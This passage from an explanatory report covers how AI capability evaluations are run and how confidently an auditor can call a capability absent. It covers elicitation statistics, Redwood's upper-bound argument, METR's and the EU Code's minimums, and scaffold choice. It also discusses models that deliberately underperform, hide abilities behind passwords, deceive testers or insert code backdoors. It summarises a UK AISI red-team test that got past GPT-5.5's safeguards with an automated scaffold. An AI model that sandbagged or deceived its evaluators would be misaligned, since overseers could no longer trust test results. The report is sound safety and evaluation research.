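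Despite this agreement, the correctness results differed. Model C met 89.7% of the correctness criteria in Singapore's runs and 74.2% in Korea's, and Model A ranked last in Singapore but first in Korea. Singapore's exclusion of some runs explains part of the difference. Korea recorded 6 runs by Model B and 9 by Model C that met no correctness criteria. Singapore recorded none, but it had excluded 5 runs by Model B and 8 by Model C. If Singapore's excluded runs are counted as meeting no criteria, the gap between the institutes shrinks from 9 percentage points to 2 for Model B and from 16 to 5 for Model C. But it grows from 4 to 9 for Model A, so the exclusions can't explain all the differences.

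In July 2026 the group of institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), published its first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They advise testers to always score outputs with the same criteria and graders, but to decide how far to standardise prompts and settings based on what they want to learn. Singapore and Korea had already used the same criteria and judge, and their results for one model still differed by 23 points. Shared scoring is therefore not enough to make results comparable when two institutes run agents in different environments.

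The guidance mostly does not cover agents. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members plan to give them particular attention next.

### A developer and an outside tester

Developers also publish scores for their own models, and outsiders can compare these scores with independent results. In April 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. CAISI (2026) rated it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

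The two had not simply run the same tests and got different scores. CAISI checked its set-up by repeating DeepSeek's result on GPQA Diamond, and succeeded. Most of the disagreement seems to come from the choice of tests, as CAISI's own scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 suggest:

| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% |
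| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 72% |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 74% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench | Software | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% |

On the first six benchmarks, the models are within about 5 points of each other. DeepSeek's model falls well behind only on the last three, none of which appears in DeepSeek's report. PortBench is not public, and only a few outsiders have had access to the ARC-AGI-2 tasks, so a developer could not easily have trained on either.

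CAISI combines the results using a method from school testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. Every 200 points on its scale triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so if Opus 4.6 solves a task half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve it about a quarter of the time.

This overall score depends on weights that another tester might set differently. CAISI weights its five subjects equally, but it ran three mathematics benchmarks on DeepSeek's model and only one each for cybersecurity and abstract reasoning. The abstract reasoning benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, therefore counts as much as the three mathematics competitions combined. The cybersecurity score is also partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the tasks.

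CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not choose the ones that made DeepSeek's model look worst. It also gave every model the same scaffold and comparable token budgets. But CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers' and suspects that its prompt, scaffold and token budget are the cause. DeepSeek and CAISI also both have a stake in the results, since DeepSeek wants users and CAISI is a US government body comparing American and Chinese models.

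CAISI could run the model itself on cloud servers because DeepSeek publishes the weights. A second institute usually needs the developer's cooperation to test a closed model. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the UK's AISI would not get access to new models from either company, and that Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month to submit a model.

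## When can an auditor say that a capability is absent?

A developer that wants to release a model often needs a finding that the model cannot do something dangerous. Failed tests alone can at best support the narrower claim that certain people, with certain tools and a certain budget, are unlikely to get the model to do it.

### One success and many failures

A model that breaks into a practice server once, without cheating or knowing the answer beforehand, has shown that it can, but a failure may only mean that the auditor didn't try well enough. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that tests can put a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether an auditor has elicited the model's best performance.

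GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common type of memory flaw) in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. With a new scaffold from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. An auditor who took the 5% as the model's limit would have greatly underestimated what it could do.

Models can also fail on purpose. No behavioural test can detect a perfect imitation of a weaker model, as Mahran (2026) argues in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, so an auditor who relies on behaviour alone must assume that the model is trying in order to say that a capability is absent.

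### The arithmetic of failed attempts

Suppose a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Then:

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate per attempt (p) | 10 attempts | 60 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 5.8% | 18.1% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 45.3% | 86.6% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 95.4% | more than 99.9% |

If a model succeeds at a task 1% of the time, an auditor who makes ten attempts will miss the ability about nine times out of ten. A better scaffold that raises the success rate to 5% increases the chance of finding the ability in ten attempts to 40%. With the old scaffold, the auditor would need 51 attempts for the same chance.

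An auditor who has seen only failures can use the formula in reverse, to find the highest success rate that is still plausible. The usual standard is 95% confidence, which means solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The answer is approximately:

95% upper limit on p = 3 ÷ n

After 60 failures, the limit is 5%, by the same calculation the financial auditor used to arrive at a sample of 60 items. After ten failures, the limit is 26%, so a model that succeeds a quarter of the time could still fail ten times in a row. The approximation gives 30% for ten failures because it is less accurate for small samples.

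Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this to safety benchmarks. The widely used AdvBench has 520 harmful prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to them, the upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or one in 174. But a model with a true rate of one in 1,000 would still get a perfect score 59% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take about 3,000 prompts. Only 299 prompts are needed if the true rate is one in 100, so Kaur rejects the view that these benchmarks are close to worthless, since they can be informative about common failures even though they reveal little about rare ones.

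The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, and auditors can easily overcount them. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has run only one trial by Kaur's count, because the prompts are all part of one strategy. Prompts written from the same template aren't fully independent either. If they come in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 520 prompts carry roughly as much information as 274 independent ones.

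A low rate can still matter if many people use the model. If an attempt succeeds one time in 1,000 on average, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate such risks by measuring how likely each test prompt is to trigger a behaviour and extrapolating from the highest probabilities. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

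### What 60 failures cover

A financial auditor can generalise from a random sample to the whole balance. An AI auditor, however, makes all 60 attempts with the same scaffold, prompt and token budget, rather than with set-ups chosen at random from all the possible ones, so the 5% limit applies only to further attempts with that same set-up.

If Auditor A had seen 60 failures in a row, it could have concluded only that single replies probably succeed less than 5% of the time. That conclusion is compatible with the 45% success rate that Auditor B's scaffold achieved with the same model.

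The choice of tasks further limits the finding. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second estimate is more uncertain because the benchmark contains only some of those questions, and it depends on the benchmark being representative. Kaur found that the prompts in two popular safety benchmarks resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 messages from real users. But those messages came from ordinary use, and real attackers' prompts may be closer to the benchmarks.

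Even a reliable limit on the success rate of single attempts does not directly limit the risk of a whole attack. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a task with four stages. The auditor starts the model at each stage ten times and sees only failures. They calculate how many single-stage attempts the model could make in real use with at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task, at 97.5% confidence. The formula allows 169 attempts if every failure sends the model back to the beginning, but only 10 if the model keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the model does no better in real use than in the test, which the auditor cannot check from the test itself.

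### Redwood's argument for an upper bound

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes what an auditor would need to do to set an upper bound on the harm a model could cause. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, starts with a measure of harm, such as the number of backdoors (hidden ways in) that a model inserts into a company's code each month. The auditor then builds a task that is similar to the real one or easier, gets the model to perform as well as it can, and uses the result to estimate the worst that could happen in real use.

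Redwood distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most that people could make a model do, for instance by building a scaffold or fine-tuning it (training it further on chosen examples). Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates what the model might do if inputs in real use trigger dangerous behaviour that did not appear in the test. In both cases, the tester replaces the real threat with a stand-in at least as dangerous.

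A red team can stand in for human attackers, but the argument depends on the team being more capable than they are. Redwood gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists who might try to misuse the model. Both groups can read the same published research, so the team should keep up as methods improve.

This argument limits the claim of absence to a particular attacker, which is easier to defend than a claim about everyone but still demanding. Barnett and Thiergart accept the argument in principle but consider it extremely likely that current tests miss important forms of attack or fail to draw out the model's full capabilities. They also doubt that evaluators can match a government's experts, whose abilities are largely secret. An outside auditor with a small team and a few days would struggle to show that it is better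 than a patient criminal group.

Auditors can compensate for limited skill or effort with access that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. They lose that advantage if someone steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them. The UK's AISI tries to match its elicitation to the skills and resources of different attackers. But in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* it calls elicitation "part science, part craft", and it is hard to show that one team is more skilled at a craft than another.

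Redwood also limits its argument to a fixed model in a fixed environment. No red team can find everything the research community might discover later. Redwood proposes repeating the tests as scaffolds and training methods improve. This works only while the developer controls the model, because the developer can't withdraw the model if a new test reveals a danger after the weights are public.

Setting an upper limit on what a model could do with new inputs is harder, because the tester has to consider why the model might do worse in the test than in real use. It may refuse dangerous requests, or it may imitate a typical human answer when it is capable of a better one. Redwood expects training a model to help with every request would remove most such behaviours, provided they also occur during that training. For the rest, the tester can fine-tune the model on the dangerous task. This works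 if the behaviour appears in the training examples, the training penalises it, and the improvement carries over to the test.

Any of these steps can fail. With only ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing, a problem specific to one test task may never come up in training. Human examples may also teach a model a worse method than its own. Redwood notes that on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, models checked their score about eight times as often as people did, so training them to work like people could make them perform worse. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can write training examples of an attack that no human has discovered.

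Redwood itself calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question". Its argument is most convincing when the model is closed, the attacker is weak and the test is recent, and much less convincing when the model is open or the attacker is a government with its own experts.

### Reasons to stop testing

No auditor can try everything, so an auditor who reports that a capability is absent needs a reason for having stopped looking. A common reason is that the score has stopped rising. One commenter in the online discussion *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?* suggests measuring how scores change as elicitation improves. If better scaffolds brought steadily smaller gains, testers could estimate how much capability they had not yet found.

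A plateau in scores is evidence only about whatever the auditor varied. On HealthBench, models stopped improving with longer runs, but the best of ten separate attempts scored far higher. A plateau at zero is even weaker evidence that a capability is absent, because every budget the auditor tried may have been too small for the task. An auditor should therefore vary the scaffold and prompts as well as the budget.

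The number of set-ups tried also matters. NAAIMES advises testers to record every change they make, including those they discard, which lets readers see whether the plateau came after three attempts or thirty. It also recommends tuning on 70% to 80% of the test items and keeping 20% to 30% for the final result. This prevents testers from fitting the set-up to the items used for that result, but leaves a smaller sample. If 25 of 100 tasks remain for the final test and the model fails them all, the upper limit on its success rate is about 11%.

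To check the auditor more directly, Kaur recommends running the same procedure on a reference model known to have the ability and counting how often the procedure finds it. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model has the ability, and the procedure never gives a false alarm. If the procedure finds the ability in the reference model 90% of the time, not finding it in the new model lowers that chance to 9%. If it finds the ability in the reference model only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to 41%.

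According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report this rate. Medicine has a similar problem with side effects. Loke, Price and Herxheimer (2007) point out in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* that researchers who actively look for side effects find substantially more of them, so a report of none means little unless the researchers describe how they looked.

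The check can mislead if the ability is easier to elicit from the reference model than it would be from the new one. Taylor and colleagues warn of this for models that hide an ability behind a password, a common way to build a reference model. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the same objection, that success on a reference model may show only that its ability was easy to elicit.

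Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that prompting does not. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) tested this on models with abilities locked behind a password, including a new type designed to resist elicitation. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both the ordinary and the resistant models, but steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked on the resistant model. *The Elicitation Game* recommends fine-tuning wherever possible.

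If a model still fails at a task after fine-tuning, that is stronger evidence that the capability is absent than a failure after prompting alone. It isn't conclusive, because researchers planted the abilities they tested, and natural ones may respond differently. Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new, so a success afterward doesn't prove that the model already had the ability. Many outside auditors also lack permission to fine-tune the model.

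Auditors can also leave a safety margin between the measured score and the level that would cause concern. METR (2024) suggests this to allow for later improvements by the developer or by someone who steals the weights. It is hard to decide how large the margin should be. Outside testers raised GPT-4's score by 8 percentage points by improving its prompts and tools, while the Naptime scaffold raised scores on its benchmark by 66. A margin based on the 8-point gain would have been far too small for Naptime. With a 66-point margin, no model could be cleared against a 20% threshold, because even a score of zero would be too close to it.

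Some developers instead test for easier abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. A model that fails the easier tasks seems to be some distance from having the dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can guarantee this order, since one improvement in training or elicitation might unlock both abilities at once. Inferring a safety margin this way is most defensible when earlier models have shown a consistent gap between the easy and hard tasks, but it is still a forecast.

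### Wording a negative finding

Gringras and Salahshoor write that without a description of the elicitation, a claim about what a model can do is a claim about one test configuration. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST, in draft guidance, tells evaluators to qualify their claims and not to apply benchmark results beyond their intended scope.

If scores are still rising at the largest budget tested, OpenAI advises the auditor to report them as performance with that scaffold and budget, not as the most the model can do. If the auditor has already pushed elicitation as far as is feasible, they should state in the report that the result is only a lower-bound estimate.

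The following wordings, for invented results, show how far different kinds of evidence go:

| Evidence | Wording it can support |
|---|---|
| 60 independent failures with one set-up | "With this set-up, the success rate on tasks like these is probably below 5%." |
| A score of 29% that is still rising at 50 million tokens | "The model can solve at least 29% of these tasks. More tokens would probably raise the score." |
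| No success with several scaffolds or after fine-tuning, using methods that found the ability in a reference model 9 times out of 10 | "Methods that usually find this ability did not find it in this model." |
| No success by a red team stronger than the expected attackers, with the weights secure | "These attackers are unlikely to get the model to do this with current methods." |

None of these results supports an unqualified claim that the model "cannot" do the task. The last comes closest, but it covers only the attackers named and goes out of date when someone publishes a better scaffold.

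## What minimum effort has been proposed or required?

A carefully worded negative finding can still rest on very little work. Several organisations have therefore proposed a minimum for elicitation, and the European Union has put one into a code that developers can follow to comply with its AI Act. The proposals differ in what they fix:

- inputs, such as the days, computing power or money an auditor must have
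- steps the auditor must go through
- results the auditor must reach by any method, such as getting as much out of the model as a likely attacker could
- disclosure, where auditors may do as little as they like but must describe it

Rules about inputs, such as days spent, are the easiest for outsiders to check, but an auditor can waste 20 days. Rules about results are closer to what readers care about, but somebody has to judge whether the auditor achieved those results. None of the main proposals sets a minimum number of tokens.

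### METR's procedure

METR's example guidelines, published in March 2024, contain the most detailed set of steps. The steps are meant to produce a score that reflects what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement, without requiring the auditor to make all of those improvements first.

METR gives three reasons for doing more than testing the model as it is. Someone who steals or downloads the model can fine-tune it. If many people use it, some will try unusual prompts and tools. And a developer could adjust a model so that it fails the tasks in the test but keeps most of the underlying ability. This is harder to hide from an auditor who is actively trying to bring that ability out.

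The auditor needs development tasks to practise on and separate test tasks for the final score. The model must have at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools. Its scaffold must let it reason step by step, run commands, see their output and manage tasks too long for its context window. An auditor with several versions of the model or scaffold uses the one that performs best.

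Next, the auditor runs the development tasks, reads the failures and sorts them into three types:

| Type of failure | Example | On development tasks | On test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious: an easy fix exists that would work on almost any task | The model refuses, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Fix all of them | Fix and rerun, repair and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real: there is no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Make a good-faith effort to fix them | Leave as failures |
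| Tradeoff: a fix would help here but might do harm on other tasks | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix the main ones, or decide to treat them as spurious | Leave as failures, or treat as spurious |

The auditor can stop once no spurious failures remain and every major type of failure has had attention. If the model keeps failing in new ways, the auditor may stop after dealing with the five most important causes of failure.

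A reviewer can check this rule by reading the transcripts of the test runs and confirming that each failed run has an explanation. The auditor must also have had a valid reason for not fixing the failure, such as that it never came up on the development tasks or that attempts to fix it there had not worked.

The procedure still leaves room for disagreement. Suppose a model solves 18 of 60 test tasks, and the auditor classes 9 of the 42 failures as spurious, 12 as tradeoffs and 21 as real. Counting the spurious failures as successes raises the score from 30% to 45%. Counting the tradeoffs as successes too raises it to 65%. METR allows either choice, so two auditors could follow the guidelines exactly on the same runs and report scores 20 percentage points apart.

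A score adjusted this way is an estimate of what the model could do after more work on it, and is also no longer a lower bound. A model that refuses a task might have failed it anyway, so counting the refusal as a success may overstate the model's ability.

METR lists several warning signs. If a model often fails easy tasks, the elicitation may be poor. If it does much better on the development tasks than on the test tasks, the auditor may have fitted the scaffold too closely to the development tasks. If the total score drops significantly after the auditor removes or repeats faulty runs, METR considers this evidence of gaming, because these repairs are supposed to help the model.

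Finally, the auditors declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they used is large enough. METR suggests that a second team could later test the declaration by trying to beat the score. The auditors declare only that no known approach would predictably bring a large gain, so another team could still try 100 strategies and find one that works. An auditor who knows few approaches can therefore make the declaration honestly after a weak test.

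METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation using them or confirmed by experiment that failures fall into these three types, and it does not appear to have published a full trial since. It still uses parts of the procedure in its time-horizon tests, where staff tune the scaffold on separate practice tasks and repair faulty runs. But these tests use a few standard scaffolds, whereas the 2024 guidelines call for the best one available.

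In August 2025, METR (2025) also released a template for developers' safety frameworks, with sections on adequate resources and rigorous evaluations. It is a model for company policy and does not replace the 2024 procedure.

### Checklists for testers

In July 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published a checklist written to standardise elicitation across its own teams. Staff establish a baseline, decide in advance what kind of analysis to do, and run a pilot study. They keep test data out of the material they use for tuning. They also look for and fix egregious failures, make sure the model has suitable tools, and try every prompting technique that might help. They report failed attempts as well as successful ones, so that colleagues do not repeat the failures.

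The institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times more compute would. It treats the more intuitive parts of the work as "evolving norms", which a working group coordinates. The checklist is a standard for one organisation's staff, who judge for themselves when they have exhausted the useful techniques. METR's five-cause rule is cruder but easier for an outsider to check.

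The guidance NAAIMES published a year later is for outside testers. It recommends one set of items for tuning, one for the final result, and a third, of two to five items, for exploring how the model behaves. Testers can also use this third set to check that their scores roughly match the developer's. A large difference may mean the hosting service is running a degraded version of the model. NAAIMES gives percentages for dividing the tasks among the sets, but only as a rule of thumb, since the number of items in each set usually matters more.

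NAAIMES built on NIST's draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as a set of preliminary, voluntary practices for how organisations choose benchmarks, run tests and report results. NIST released the draft in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. NAAIMES was still citing the draft in July.

Neither document sets a minimum level of effort. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), a response to the draft, The Box Commons asked NIST to address evaluations used for certification, because results increasingly influence regulatory compliance and insurance. An insurer needs to know whether a test was good enough, which a list of good practices does not establish.

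### The EU Code of Practice

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) is the closest thing to a legal requirement. The Commission describes it as a voluntary tool that developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Act is binding, so developers who do not sign the Code must show compliance in another way. The Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the part on safety and security, and Meta and the large Chinese developers are not on the list.

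The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which applies to the most advanced models, requires signatories to use "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation" (Appendix 3.2). Their techniques must minimise the risk of under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives its testers. Examples in the chapter include fine-tuning, prompt engineering, and changes to computing power, scaffolds and tools.

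Appendix 3.2 also sets two minimums that are more specific. Testers must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". They must also match the conditions in which people are expected to use the model, such as the scaffold and tools in a product the developer plans to build on it.

Both rules are about results, so a developer could not satisfy them by testing a model only on single replies if likely attackers would give it a scaffold and a command line. But a signatory has to decide who the likely attackers are and how skilled they are at elicitation, which the Code offers no way to measure.

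Appendix 3.4 requires that teams have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their evaluations. As an example, the European Commission says that "a period of at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and evaluation methods. Teams must also have "adequate compute budgets", including for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. They need enough staff, and engineering support to find the bugs and refusals that can make a model look weaker than it is. Where appropriate, they must also have access to the version of the model with the fewest safety restrictions.

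The Code gives twenty business days, or four weeks, as an example. METR's engineers have spent two to three weeks improving the scaffold for a single model, and METR's test runs typically take another one to two weeks. That totals three to five weeks, so the Code's example is realistic for one thorough evaluation but leaves little spare time. The actual obligation is to provide as much time as the risk and the method require, which could be more or less than four weeks.

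The Code describes people who might steal a model more precisely than people who might misuse one. Its security rules define non-state attackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Ten people working for three months would put in about 600 working days, compared with 80 for a testing team of four over the Code's example period of 20 business days. The Code does not apply this definition to elicitation, but the comparison shows how hard it could be for testers to match a determined group in that time.

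Appendix 3.5 extends the same access, time and resources to independent external evaluators, whom signatories must usually involve. Signatories do not need them if the model is similar to one already accepted as safe, or if they search properly and find nobody qualified. Lighter tests during development do not have to meet these standards.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, notes in its *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) that the Code also requires signatories to leave a safety margin to account for under-elicitation. According to the overview, the Commission could enforce the rules from 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have another year to comply.

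### How companies measured up

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared what eight companies had each published about one model with the requirements of Appendix 3.2. It found relevant information for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and marked Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud as "Not Mentioned".

The three companies that reported something used quite different methods. Anthropic rewrote prompts after studying failures in its tests on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and tested versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that did not refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI gave GPT-5 12 attempts at some cybersecurity challenges. It also said it had used custom training, scaffolds and prompts where relevant, but did not say in which evaluations. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro between 10 and 50 attempts at cybersecurity tasks. On AI research tasks, it mentioned 43 runs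 of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours, with each set totalling about 32 hours.

A reader cannot tell from this whether 12 attempts or 50 is state of the art. The review is good evidence that disclosure was poor but only weak evidence that elicitation was, because a company with a blank entry may have done elicitation without describing it. Some of the models also came out before the Code existed, and four of the five companies with blank entries are not listed as signatories.

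### Assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose minimum inputs that depend on how much confidence readers need. Their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) cover a company's security and management as well as its models. The costs below are their own loose estimates:

| Level | Duration | Access to the model | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions through a programming interface, with the model's written reasoning | $300,000 to $600,000 |
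| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Partial access to internals, with the option to remove all safeguards | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access, with checks on the hardware | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors cannot yet carry out AAL-3 or AAL-4 audits.

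An AAL-1 audit can find dangerous abilities that show up under standard methods but, according to the proposal, not those that take sophisticated elicitation to reveal. In the proposal's example of an AAL-1 conclusion, auditors found no evidence in three weeks that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Three weeks is five business days shorter than the EU's example period.

At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations and look for models that hide their abilities, which should narrow the elicitation gap. But the levels mostly describe how long an audit lasts, what auditors can see and how far they must trust the company. They do not specify how many scaffolds to try or how many tokens to use, so an auditor who has full access but is unskilled at elicitation could still miss a great deal.

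### Reporting standards

Disclosure rules don't specify how much effort is enough. For example, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society for *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which sets out what a developer should report about tests of chemical and biological abilities. They state that the standard covers the quality of the report, not of the test.

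A report's account of elicitation should include the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, a sufficiently detailed description of the techniques, how many times the testers ran the evaluation, and what happened under other conditions. Developers should also state two things that bear directly on negative findings: which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and how long people had to interpret the results before the model's release.

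Some of these details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving sensitive material to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publishing a statement from that body. The summary checklist has no separate item for the token budget, whereas OpenAI's list for audit reports includes turns, tokens, retries, elapsed time and cost.

Staufer and colleagues proposed Audit Cards in 2025 to describe the circumstances of an audit. According to McCaslin and colleagues, the cards record limits on resources, such as computing power and access to data, and whether anyone independently reviewed the work. An outside team that had three days and no permission to fine-tune could state this on the card, so readers would know that a low score came from a constrained test.

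Neither standard directly makes anyone test better. A developer might do more to avoid publishing an embarrassing description, but only if readers understand and care about it.

### Fixed and tailored scaffolds

In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI argues that the right minimum depends on the claim. It pairs each of its three kinds of claim with a scaffold:

| Claim | Suitable scaffold |
|---|---|
| The model can do a certain kind of task | The strongest credible set-up, with the tools and budget a capable user would have |
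| One model is better than another | The same scaffold for both, or a fixed set of scaffolds chosen in advance |
| The safeguards withstand attack | A set-up built for the strongest attack that the relevant adversary could credibly make |

The UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5's safeguards is an example of the last kind. Its experts found a way around the safeguards, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a scaffold that reapplied the trick at every turn. The attack worked on all the malicious cybersecurity requests that OpenAI had supplied. A test with ordinary prompts could have missed how serious the weakness was. OpenAI adds that too large a budget can make an attack look likelier or more severe than it would be in practice.

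OpenAI also sets a modest minimum, asking outside testers of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, so that the model has the tools and working loop its users are likely to have. It gives testers advice on how to get the best performance. The baseline would rule out a test like Auditor A's, with one reply and no tools, but it is only a starting point and sets no token budget.

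The playbook shows a tradeoff in any effort to standardize audits. A shared scaffold makes results comparable but can understate what a model can do. If auditors tailor their scaffolds instead, a difference between two scores may reflect the auditors' work.

A rule that fixes the scaffold can make auditors' results agree more closely without making them more accurate. In Starace's comparison on GAIA, for example, two auditors who both used ReAct would probably have reported similar results for Claude Opus 4.7, but both would have understated its ability on the harder tasks by at least 14 points.

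A shared scaffold may also suit some models better than others. OpenAI suggests using the open-source version of Codex to compare coding agents from different developers. This is practical because anyone can inspect it, but OpenAI's models may be better adapted to it than other developers' models. To rule this out, an auditor would have to run the comparison in at least one other scaffold.

OpenAI considers it impractical for now to build a separate scaffold for every task and model. As a compromise, it proposes a fixed set of reasonably strong scaffolds. Each auditor would run every scaffold and could report both the individual scores and the best one. The individual scores can be compared across auditors, and the best score is closer to the model's maximum performance than the score from a single scaffold chosen blindly.

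Using three scaffolds takes about three times as many runs. If auditors pick the best scaffold using the same tasks they report, the result will also be slightly biased, because the best scaffold may have done well partly by luck. They can avoid this by choosing the scaffold on the tuning tasks and reporting its score on the others. A model that needs an unusual tool would still look weak in every scaffold in the set, so an audit that aims to show that an ability is absent also needs some work tailored to the model.

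### Two weak tests under these rules

Auditor A allowed one reply and no tools, and Auditor D stopped every run at 2 million tokens. The table shows whether each proposal would have prevented these tests, assuming that it applied to them:

| Proposal | Auditor A's test | Auditor D's test |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 2024 guidelines | Ruled out, because the model must be able to run commands | Unclear, because a wrong token limit counts as a bug but METR does not say which limit is right |
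| EU Code, Appendix 3.2 | Ruled out if likely attackers use tools | Probably ruled out, because attackers can afford more tokens |
| AAL-1 | Probably ruled out, if standard methods for such tasks include tools | Allowed |
| OpenAI's Codex baseline | Ruled out | Allowed |
| STREAM | Allowed if the report describes it | Allowed if the report describes it |

Most of the proposals would catch a test with no tools, but they do much less to catch one with too small a budget. Appendix 3.2 comes closest, because a budget cap that saves a few dollars is hard to defend if an attacker could easily spend that much. But a regulator would have to make that argument case by case.

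### Objections to a minimum

Developers may come to treat the minimum as the norm. A developer that now allows 30 days for testing could cut this to 20 and cite the Code as justification. This could also happen outside Europe, since CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the chapter may indicate the norms that shape global expectations. Brundage and colleagues also worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise".

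The reply to this objection is that many audits currently fall below any reasonable minimum. Outside assessors often get only days with a model, so 20 business days would be an improvement for most of them. The objection is stronger for developers' own tests, where staff may already spend longer. The Code's wording partly addresses it, because a developer must provide adequate time even when that is more than 20 days.

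Precise minimums also go out of date. A minimum of 10 million tokens might have seemed generous in early 2025, but the later models AISI tested needed at least 30 million to finish its simulated company network. METR's 2024 guidelines have a similar problem because they suggest GPT-4 as a reference model. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter recommend emergency updates only in rare cases and regular reviews, for instance every two years, which is a long time in this field.

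The Code tries to avoid this problem by requiring the "state of the art", which changes without anyone rewriting the text. But nobody has settled what the phrase covers. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that neither the Act nor the Code establishes who decides what counts, or how to resolve competing claims. It proposes that the EU's AI Office keep a register of current methods, and accept a method only if it is feasible, proportionate and open to independent checks. Without something like this, two auditors can both claim to be state of the art while using very different scaffolds.

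A stopping rule based on the model's own results would stay useful longer than a fixed minimum. The rule could require an auditor to keep raising the budget until the score levels off or, as METR suggests, to keep fixing the main causes of failure. Newer models would then automatically get larger budgets, and a reviewer could check the logs. The rule would have to cover scaffolds as well as budgets.

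Higher minimums may favour large auditors. Few small organisations can afford to run a $300,000 audit, and fewer auditors would mean fewer independent opinions. NAAIMES acknowledges that outside testers are often short of resources, but leaves open whether a cheaper version of an evaluation counts as good practice and which steps such testers should prioritise.

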